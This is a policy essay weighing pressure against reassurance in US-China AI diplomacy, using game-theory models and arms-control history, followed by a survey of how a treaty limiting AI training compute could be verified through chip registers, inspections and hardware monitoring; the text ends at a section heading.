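McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before he worked on AI, makes the fullest case for tightening first. His argument has three premises:

- China will not accept limits in good faith while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.
- Tighter controls would widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.
- From that far behind, Beijing would value even modest limits on American AI enough to accept limits of its own. It would then keep them, for fear that better American models would catch it cheating.

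The only alternatives McGuire sees are for Washington to let China catch up and hope it behaves well, or to wait for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. He would hold safety talks in the meantime but does not expect them to produce limits soon.

Others share parts of this view. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter rules could secure a 12-to-24-month lead, and that engagement with China on safety works best when the lead is large. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May 2026 that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) that the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the timing, because the first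 broad chip controls were already 19 months old when the talks took place.

### Would China refuse limits while it can catch up?

China's record on arms control supports McGuire's argument. He notes that Beijing has long refused substantive arms control with Washington, and that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. When Beall mentioned in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear cooperation, a Chinese counterpart expressed the same belief, replying that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

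The strategists' view has some historical support. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the talks that led to the 1991 START treaty, argues that the United States used those talks to shift the nuclear balance in its favour. But a government that has learned this lesson will be most afraid to negotiate when it is weak. The evidence that China distrusts arms control is therefore also evidence against McGuire's third premise, that weakness would lead Beijing to negotiate.

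It is less certain that China is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites research that found no support for the idea in Chinese rhetoric or investment. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, add that a country that put the race above everything else would not turn away Nvidia's H200 chips. But Beijing could refuse foreign chips now to catch up later with its own. McGuire's argument requires only that China values catching up more than it values a limit, and Washington has never publicly offered it a limit that would also bind American companies.

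### Would tighter controls widen the lead?

The best reason to think so is China's shortage of compute. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese labs were short of compute both because of the controls and because they had less money.

Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap narrowed over three years of tightening. They think denial pushed China into building a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That figure measures popularity, though, and a cheap model can be popular even if it is a year behind.

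Anthropic instead attributes the narrow gap to loopholes in the chip rules and the copying of American models, and stricter rules could reduce both. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without controls, so the narrowing does not show whether the restrictions backfired or were just incomplete.

China's substitution of domestic chips for American ones may matter more for the timing. Pressure can speed up this effort, which began before the controls. If substitution takes five or ten years, tighter controls might widen the US lead at first and then become less effective, and McGuire's plan would work only if Beijing conceded before that happened.

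The starting point is also uncertain. The eight-month figure matches a Commerce Department analysis of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that Axios reported in May. Two months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Xiao says shocked Silicon Valley by how close it came to the American frontier.

### Would a wide lead produce an agreement?

McGuire says much more about why Beijing would want limits than about why Washington would. If the United States were two years ahead, it would have less to fear from Chinese models, and so less to gain by accepting limits on itself in order to restrain them. Beijing might well ask for limits then, but Washington could refuse.

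One answer is that a country with a long lead can slow down and still be ahead afterwards. Anthropic makes the related point that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety checks. But this only gives the United States a reason to slow down by itself when it needs to, and does not explain why it would sign an agreement.

McGuire's argument about detection also has a gap. He thinks no agreement could be verified today, and he relies on the American lead to solve the problem, since the United States could use superior models to find Chinese cheating and make reprisals frightening. But models that good at searching Chinese networks would be just as good at sabotaging them, and China would have no comparable way to check on the United States. To Beijing, such an agreement would look a lot like the arms control its strategists warn about.

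Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favour pressure, but Chinese fears lead them to a different conclusion. They expect Beijing to refuse any deal on pacing (slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up) that would leave China permanently in second place, so they would use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal. McGuire would impose the restrictions first and discuss limits later.

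### The case for reassurance

Advocates of starting with reassurance say that Washington already has plenty of leverage through its chips, economy and allies, but lacks Chinese trust. They argue that another round of controls would reduce that trust further while adding to leverage that is already ample. Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing took offence years ago, so lifting them now would give up the advantage without restoring goodwill.

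Washington has had little leverage over AI safety, partly because Beijing doubts that conceding would bring relief. Leverage therefore depends partly on trust, although both sides treat the two as separate.

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust without a treaty. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. If the other side does, the next concession is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds firmly, and it keeps the means to defend itself throughout.

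President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. McGuire credits the treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October. Both explanations may be right, because leaders frightened by a crisis still need a safe way to begin cooperating.

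In a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, a friendly gesture is convincing only if it is too risky for a government that plans to take advantage of the other side, but not for one that wants mutual restraint. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, although the participants were not running governments.

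By this standard, Xiao's request for no new restrictions just before talks is almost too easy to grant. Delaying the November 2026 chip rule by a few weeks would have done Washington little harm, though advance warning might have let Chinese companies rent more foreign chips first. But a government that only wanted to hold China back could accept the same delay, so a Chinese official would learn much less from it than from the restraint in the earlier worked example.

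Binding safety rules for American companies, which some Chinese experts already want, would be a bigger sacrifice and so more convincing. They would also make American AI safer even if Beijing did nothing in return. China could send signals too. Xiao concedes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda or specific objectives for the AI Dialogue. China requires developers to pass a security assessment before they release a model to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the process by the end of 2025. But because the same system enforces censorship, Americans can learn little from it about how seriously Beijing takes dangerous capabilities. They would learn more if China published test results for those capabilities.

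### Would Beijing take concessions and give nothing back?

American critics of reassurance can point to Trump's recent decision to allow H200 sales. The Carnegie Endowment could find nothing that China had given in return, and six weeks earlier Trump had won a trade truce without offering the chips.

The episode is a poor test of reassurance, however. Osgood's method requires governments to say what a concession is for and what response they would welcome. Washington asked Beijing for nothing in particular, took a quarter of the revenue, and offered chips that Beijing turned out not to want in large numbers. The sale does show that a concession without a stated purpose is likely to get nothing in return.

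The Beijing summit of May 2026 is a little more encouraging. Harding (2026) notes in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation analysis deeply wary of China, that the summit brought no new export controls or tariffs. He thinks the United States won aircraft and farm sales without compromising its security. The presidents also agreed there to open AI talks, so restraint coincided with some gains. But they met just as amicably in Shenzhen three days after a major new chip rule, so it is hard to credit restraint for those gains.

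### How much would racing pay?

Much of the disagreement is about one number. The payoffs below are invented and apply to one government, which has to choose without knowing what its rival, facing the same choice, will do.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain yourself | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Let t be the government's trust, meaning the probability it gives to its rival's restraint. Restraint then pays 4t on average. If racing against a restrained rival pays 3, racing pays 3t + 2(1 − t), which is 2 + t. Restraint is better when

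4t > 2 + t, or t > 2/3.

A government will race if it is 60% sure that its rival won't, but not if it is 70% sure. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, which reassurance can solve.

If racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of 5, the average payoff from racing is 2 + 3t. That is more than 4t, the average payoff from restraint, at every level of trust, so a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires changing the payoffs. Reassurance cannot solve it, because learning that the rival is harmless only makes racing safer.

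The fear of reprisal that McGuire describes could lower China's payoff from racing while the United States held back. If China expected a punishment worth 2, that payoff would fall from 5 to 3. But China would still need to be more than two-thirds confident of American restraint before holding back itself, and a campaign of maximum pressure seems unlikely to build that confidence.

A wider American lead would also change each country's payoff when both race. In the version where racing against a restrained rival yields 3, China would need only 50% trust to prefer restraint if losing the race cut its payoff from 2 to 1. The United States would need 75% if winning raised its payoff from 2 to 3. If the lead were so large that the United States always got more than 4 from racing, it would race whatever Beijing promised.

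*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, since the danger is so great that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, fear of being beaten leads countries to race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, and voluntary pauses fail because they don't change the payoffs. Which account of the payoffs is right depends largely on how likely leaders think they are to lose control of their own AI. Officials who think this unlikely will see more to gain from racing than those who are more worried.

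### What models of technology races add

In the table, the rivals are equals who choose once. Researchers have built models in which one side leads, the danger grows as the rivals race, and each can respond to the other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between the two. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ a measure of how dangerous racing is. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

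- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples, the danger is 0.9, between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1, so the companies could end up either both pacing or both racing. From a level start, their formulas give each company about 0.40 per unit of starting profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race. A company slightly ahead that slows down alone, and speeds up again once its rival has drawn level, gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. This 1.5% loss is enough to make it race. Faster safety research and more patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

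Pacing in this model also means that the leader lets the follower catch up, after which they advance together. The leader may refuse if safety research is too far behind. A wider gap between leader and follower also makes waiting less attractive, and maximum pressure would widen that gap.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and when the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the rival reacts quickly. Decoupling could slow that reaction by leaving each country with fewer people who understand what the other is building. But openness also has risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which knowing too much about a rival's progress leads competitors to skimp on safety.

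Roussel and colleagues' own model gives some support to the idea that a leader would hold back. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how severe the catastrophe would be relative to the prize. Both countries pause when it is severe enough, and both race when it is much less severe, especially if they are nearly level. In between, both would pause in some cases if they trusted each other, while in others the leader pauses but the follower races to overtake it. A wide lead could therefore make restraint sensible for Washington but not for Beijing, the reverse of what McGuire expects.

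In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares some technology and the follower gives up the most dangerous research. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is too far behind cannot threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep sharing. Sharing technology works better than giving money because it keeps the follower close enough to make that threat.

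Without a bargain, a follower is also most dangerous in the middle of the range. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, finds that a capable follower cuts corners on safety when the rivals are very hostile, while one far behind gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this. Pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and they took more risks when they were behind or when their opponent had just taken one.

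If these models are roughly right, McGuire's plan might reduce the danger from China by making it give up, but then the plan would not produce the agreement it is meant to. China would also first have to pass through the stage at which a hostile follower is most tempted to cut corners. These conclusions come from simplified games, and small changes in the games' assumptions can reverse them.

### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

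The best historical test is NATO's dual-track decision of December 1979, which combined a threat with an offer. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had nothing comparable there. NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 and offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. It also promised to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe, a small reassurance that people tend to forget.

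In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped their missiles of this kind. They refused, and left the talks when the American missiles arrived in November 1983. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to a Brookings history of the negotiations (2016), and more than two-thirds of those were Soviet.

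Advocates of pressure can say that Moscow accepted in 1987 roughly what it had rejected in 1981, and that the main difference was the American missiles in Europe. Those missiles probably mattered, since without them the United States would have had little to trade, but they don't explain the timing. Their arrival ended the talks, and a treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He wanted to cut military spending and believed the Soviet Union could not be safe while its rivals felt threatened.

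Reagan had changed as well. From January 1984 he spoke publicly about the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war, and he met Gorbachev in 1985 and 1986. Mass protests in Western Europe had also given NATO governments a strong reason to want a treaty. The New Republic disputes the wider belief that Reagan's toughness ended the Cold War.

Gorbachev's concessions fit Kydd's theory well. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a missile treaty must also limit American work on missile defence. He then accepted inspectors on Soviet bases and gave up more than 1,800 missiles in return for fewer than 850 American ones. A Soviet leader preparing to attack Western Europe would have been foolish to do any of this, so Western governments had good reason to trust Gorbachev more afterwards. The side under pressure made the most convincing gestures, which suggests that pressure and reassurance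 are compatible.

The INF Treaty supports maximum pressure less than it seems to, because the Soviets were ahead in intermediate-range missiles. They refused limits while NATO had no such missiles and accepted them once it did. By analogy, the United States would be the country resisting limits on AI, and a stronger China would make it more willing to negotiate. The analogy is loose, since the two superpowers were roughly equal in nuclear weapons overall. Still, the treaty was signed after the gap in these missiles had narrowed, whereas McGuire wants the US lead in AI to grow.

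### Pressure and reassurance together

Beall proposes combining pressure with cooperation through a "competition floor". The United States would tighten export controls and compete as hard as it could above the floor, while the two countries would cooperate below it against the weaponisation of AI and against AI that escapes human control. He thinks pressure is already working, because the Chinese experts he met complained about American controls and then asked to talk about managing risks. But McGuire says Beijing had long wanted an AI dialogue, so the controls may have had little to do with the request.

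The floor would work for talks and incident alerts, which both countries want anyway. It would not produce limits on frontier development, because those would restrict the competition Beall wants to leave unrestrained.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a gentler combination of pressure and reassurance. Washington would tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own chips to maintain a fixed advantage in compute. Chinese companies would at least know what to expect. But the policy would also keep China permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib think Beijing will never accept in a deal.

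The dual-track decision suggests a different order. NATO proposed a limit, offered to give up its own missiles in exchange, and set a date for deploying them if talks failed, so Moscow could see from the start how to avoid the deployment. An American version would begin by proposing a limit on frontier AI that bound both countries, then name the restriction that would follow if China refused and the relief it would get if China agreed. Threatening China before proposing a limit would look like the containment that Chinese commentators already suspect. An offer without a threat might be enough in a trust dilemma, but not if the payoff for racing is 5.

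NATO gave the Soviets four years' notice of its missile deployment, but Washington could not give China that much notice with chips. The Soviets had no way to make the American missiles irrelevant by 1983, whereas Chinese companies would spend four years stockpiling chips and building substitutes. Washington's threat would need a short deadline, or it would have to target something that nobody can stockpile, such as rented compute or the servicing of chipmaking machines.

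The harder problem is what the United States can offer. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for pacing frontier AI development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported this. But Trump has rejected calls to slow down. Until an American president is willing to negotiate limits on American development, Washington can offer Beijing relief from chip controls but not a mutual limit.

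## How an AI agreement could be verified through computing hardware

Most proposals for verifying a limit on AI development start with the chips that train models, an approach called compute-based governance. Chips are much harder to hide than models. A finished model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, and a government could hide a forbidden one from inspectors, so it would be hard to check a limit by examining models.

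Inspectors could verify an AI agreement by counting chips. The largest training runs need tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. The chips also need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 150 megawatts. Chips are easier to count than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up almost no space.

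The main ideas date from Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model). Under its proposal, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Developers would keep records that could prove to an inspector how a training run had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips.

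### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the time available:

chips = total operations / (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs

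10^27 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 290,000 chips.

Those chips would draw more than 400 megawatts at the power use Teague and colleagues estimate. A developer willing to wait longer, or one with better chips, would need far fewer chips.

| Size of run (operations) | Time | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 | 100 days | 10^15 | 290,000 |
| 10^27 | 1 year | 10^15 | 79,000 |
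| 10^27 | 100 days | 5 × 10^15 | 58,000 |
| 10^27 | 1 year | 5 × 10^15 | 16,000 |
| 10^25 | 100 days | 10^15 | 2,900 |
| 10^24 | 100 days | 10^15 | 290 |

The last rows matter because people disagree about where to set the limit. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four cap the size of training runs, two at 10^27 operations, one at 10^25, and one (the draft treaty against superintelligence) at 10^24. The limit determines whether inspectors would be looking for an industrial campus or a single room.

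Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, which makes it harder to complete a large run by using fewer chips for longer. The stricter cap is 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need almost eight years for a run of 10^27 operations.

Any fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^27-operation run with 36,000 chips instead of 290,000. Developers can also copy abilities from a larger model by distillation, or improve an existing model without starting a new large run.

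Reinforcement learning weakens the limit further. A model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever led to the good attempts. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' queries and is fairly easy to spread over several sites. Because the process starts from a finished model, it can add valuable skills with far fewer operations than the original training run. The draft treaty sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 operations for such additions, but 29 H100s could reach that in 100 days.

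Models can also solve harder problems if they compute for longer while in use, and a limit on training runs would not prevent this. A cap on the total number of chips would constrain it, but would also restrict ordinary commercial services.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that limiting compute could not hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments had time to prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap to develop.

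### Declaring chips and sites

Each government would begin by listing its large data centres and the chips in them, and developers would report their large training runs. The lists would show how much compute each country had and where. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

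Governments could start using declarations of large computing sites now. European law already sets a compute threshold above which developers have extra duties, as Biden's revoked executive order did. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 possible mechanisms, found that regulators rely on figures reported by the companies themselves and cannot check them independently. Declarations are useful because they give inspectors a specific claim to test and make any large site missing from the list a violation.

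### Tracing chips from the factory

Inspectors would then need to know whether the lists were complete. Each new AI chip could receive a hard-to-forge identity at the factory, and a register could record each sale of the chip until it is destroyed. Inspectors would check random samples of chips against the register. The register would show each government how fast the other was adding compute and which organisations were getting it.

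Ansari thinks a register of chips is achievable soon, and location checks could help keep it up to date. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracing to work even if an agreement covered small clusters, as long as a few suppliers dominate production. In the worst case, governments could halt the factories. That would require China to open its chip factories to inspection as well.

The weakness of this approach is the chips already sold. Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. If one state secretly controlled a million chips as fast as the H100 and could use them together, it could complete 10^27 operations in 29 days. One state is very unlikely to have them all, but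 a tenth of them could complete the same number of operations in under ten months.

### Inspecting sites

At a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips, read their IDs and check the building for hidden rooms. They could leave sealed cameras, as international nuclear inspectors do. They could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of the chips on a site's list were missing, a random check of 300 entries would find at least one missing chip 95% of the time, however large the site was.

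Ansari rates inspection as ready for use. The host would have to let foreign inspectors see how it arranges and connects its machines, and perhaps other equipment nearby. Escorts can limit what inspectors see, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), advises governments to keep AI chips away from advanced military hardware. But a visit only establishes that the chips are there, because they look the same whether they have been running a chatbot or training a forbidden model.

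### Establishing what the chips computed

The hardest technical step is for the operator to show that its account of the computing work is true and complete without handing over its models. Engineers have proposed building features into the chips, attaching devices to them, and using sensors together with partial reruns of the work.

Features built into the chips would reveal the most. A chip could be designed to start only with approved software, and then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Some leading chips already have a basic form of this, called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. Security is the main weakness. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections made by large companies. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a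 chip after selling it, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would use a separate processor next to the AI chip to check compliance. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The processor would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. If somebody opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the parts into new hardware and adding them to existing chips.

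A flexHEG could report what a chip did, or it could stop the chip from breaking a rule. Enforcing rules on the chip would save inspectors a lot of work, but whoever controlled the rules could shut down another country's AI industry. Some designs would therefore require several governments to approve any change to the rules.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, suggest monitoring the cables in and out of a data centre instead of every chip. Their device would compute a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not disclose the data. Splitters in the optical fibre would let each side watch the other's equipment, so they would not need a processor that both trust. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would not stop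 a forbidden training run inside the building, but it should make it very hard to send the results out by cable. Guards and cameras would have to stop people from carrying the results out.

A hash proves nothing until someone compares it with the original data. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. The inspecting government would pick a hash, and the operator would load the matching data and code into the neutral machines. The machines would recompute the hash, repeat part of the declared work and report only whether the results agreed. Random checks would be enough here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records.

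Verifying a training run by repeating it is difficult because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order, so results can differ slightly even when nobody has cheated. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares gradients, the adjustments a model makes as it learns, and accepts small differences. Any such tolerance may also let some cheating go undetected. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of training that inspectors could check with much less work than repeating the run, although the effort still grows with the run's length. Mathematical proofs that a computation was correct would avoid repetition, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

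Sensors can help find work that an operator did not declare. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during normal, permitted work. A monitor based on those recordings then flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. But if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it. The result is promising, but it comes from one chip, and a government would have much more time and money to find a way around the sensor.

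### Looking for undeclared sites

Even a perfect check on known chips would not detect hidden ones. Inspectors would look for hidden data centres in satellite images, electricity records and building permits, and could ask to visit suspicious buildings at short notice.

Satellites can find data centres without the other government's permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten put the rough lower limit for detection at 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Above that size, a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In the test they rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

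A larger site could escape detection if a government tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely location for such sites than a bunker or a disguised factory. A site at the upper end of that size range could complete a run of 10^27 operations within a year, and any of them could easily complete one of 10^24. Satellites could therefore help verify a high limit on computation, but not the draft treaty's lower limit.

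People may notice violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying, none of which needs new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4 and Google credited more than 1,200 with work on Gemini, so a secret project of that kind would have many potential witnesses. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a secret project may need fewer people than GPT-4 or Gemini did.

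### Where the proposals disagree

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers: features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify a whole agreement by itself, with the others as backups. Harack and colleagues are less confident in evidence from staff. They would use it as a second source, but would not let an agreement depend on it.

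The two studies also differ on hardware. Harack and colleagues see confidential computing on existing chips as a quick way to start, while Baker and colleagues expect that capable opponents could break it. Both have doubts about adding new features to chips. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices, which they think might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install. Baker and colleagues warn that the best network taps would require companies to redesign the equipment around the chips, and that a precise system might need millions of devices.

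Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. This conclusion covers only sites that inspectors can reach. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden sites of that size to fail. If both are right, an agreement would depend on tracing nearly every chip from the factory, as well as on good monitoring devices.

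Ansari points out that the tools most needed for a treaty, such as metering inside chips and proof of training, are the least developed. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, but that might change before the tools are ready. Engineers have tested parts of the system, but nobody has tested the complete system against a government determined to cheat.

### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

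A country might still refuse a verification system that worked, because inspectors would learn more than whether the country was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage, and sometimes no amount of monitoring does both.

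Their model comes down to a comparison, slightly simplified here. Let p be the chance of catching a state that cheats, S what that state would lose if the agreement ended, and G what it expects to gain by cheating. The state complies if

p × S > G.

More intrusive monitoring raises p, but it also gives the inspecting state secrets that would help it in a conflict. That state then demands better terms to stay in the agreement, which leaves less for the other state and lowers S. The numbers below are invented, with G set to 3.

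| Monitoring | p | S | p × S | Does the agreement hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and spies only | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | No |
| Full inspections | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | No |
| Inspections that protect most secrets | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 | Yes |

Coe and Vaynman found the problem in three very different periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted thorough inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the great powers managed to limit only their largest warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, other governments were never sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes.

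An AI agreement could be especially hard to verify because outsiders can easily see a large data centre but cannot tell what it is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on that work to place AI between missile silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a pathogen.

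### Model weights and military computing

Inspecting AI models carries a risk that inspecting missile silos does not, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. If Chinese inspectors stole the weights of Mythos, China would gain one of the best American tools for finding software flaws, and the United States would lose much of its lead. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so it would want very strong protection before letting Chinese inspectors near the weights.

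Hashes and a neutral data centre are meant to provide that protection. The weights would enter a guarded building and only a short answer would leave. But both governments would have to believe that the building's machines had no hidden way to send data out. The tests would also need limits, because an inspector who could ask unlimited questions might learn a lot from the answers.

Military computing is harder to protect in this way, because even the amount and timing of the work can be secret. The same chips might serve customers in the morning and analyse intelligence at night. Daley points out that monitors could learn which sites do national security work, how quickly a country can bring more compute into use, and where its bottlenecks are. A sudden rise in activity at one site could reveal an upcoming operation. The inspecting government could also store the records and study them years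 later with better AI.

If the agreement exempted military sites, each government could move its forbidden training there. A fixed allowance might work better. Suppose each country could keep the equivalent of 20,000 H100s away from inspectors. Those chips would need about four years for a training run of 10^27 operations, so a country could use them for a good deal of secret work without breaking a ceiling of that size. However, it could still use them for a lot of reinforcement learning, and the inspecting side would need to be sure that the other country was not hiding more chips than the allowance permitted. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to a secret location.

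Better monitoring technology may not make these bargains easier. Daley argues that AI that is better at spotting forbidden training will also be better at extracting secrets from the same records. The host may then release less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley would design each monitoring channel to give only the answer the agreement requires, and let the host check what it had disclosed. No one yet knows whether such a channel can be built to withstand a determined government.

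The governments would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could describe what inspectors would miss under each proposal, but not how much risk was acceptable. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

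A first AI agreement might make a similar compromise and limit only what outsiders can see, such as the number and size of large data centres. That would protect model weights and military work, and satellites could check much of it. But the limit would not cover what the chips were computing, and it would become less effective as training became cheaper.

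## What separate chip supplies do to verification

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement assume that the chips come from Nvidia or a company like it. China increasingly uses its own chips, which American companies neither sell nor track. That makes Chinese compute harder to count, and security features in American chips cannot cover all of it. But equipment attached outside a chip could work regardless of who made the chip, and Beijing may be more willing to admit inspectors to data centres full of hardware it controls.

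### What changes at each step

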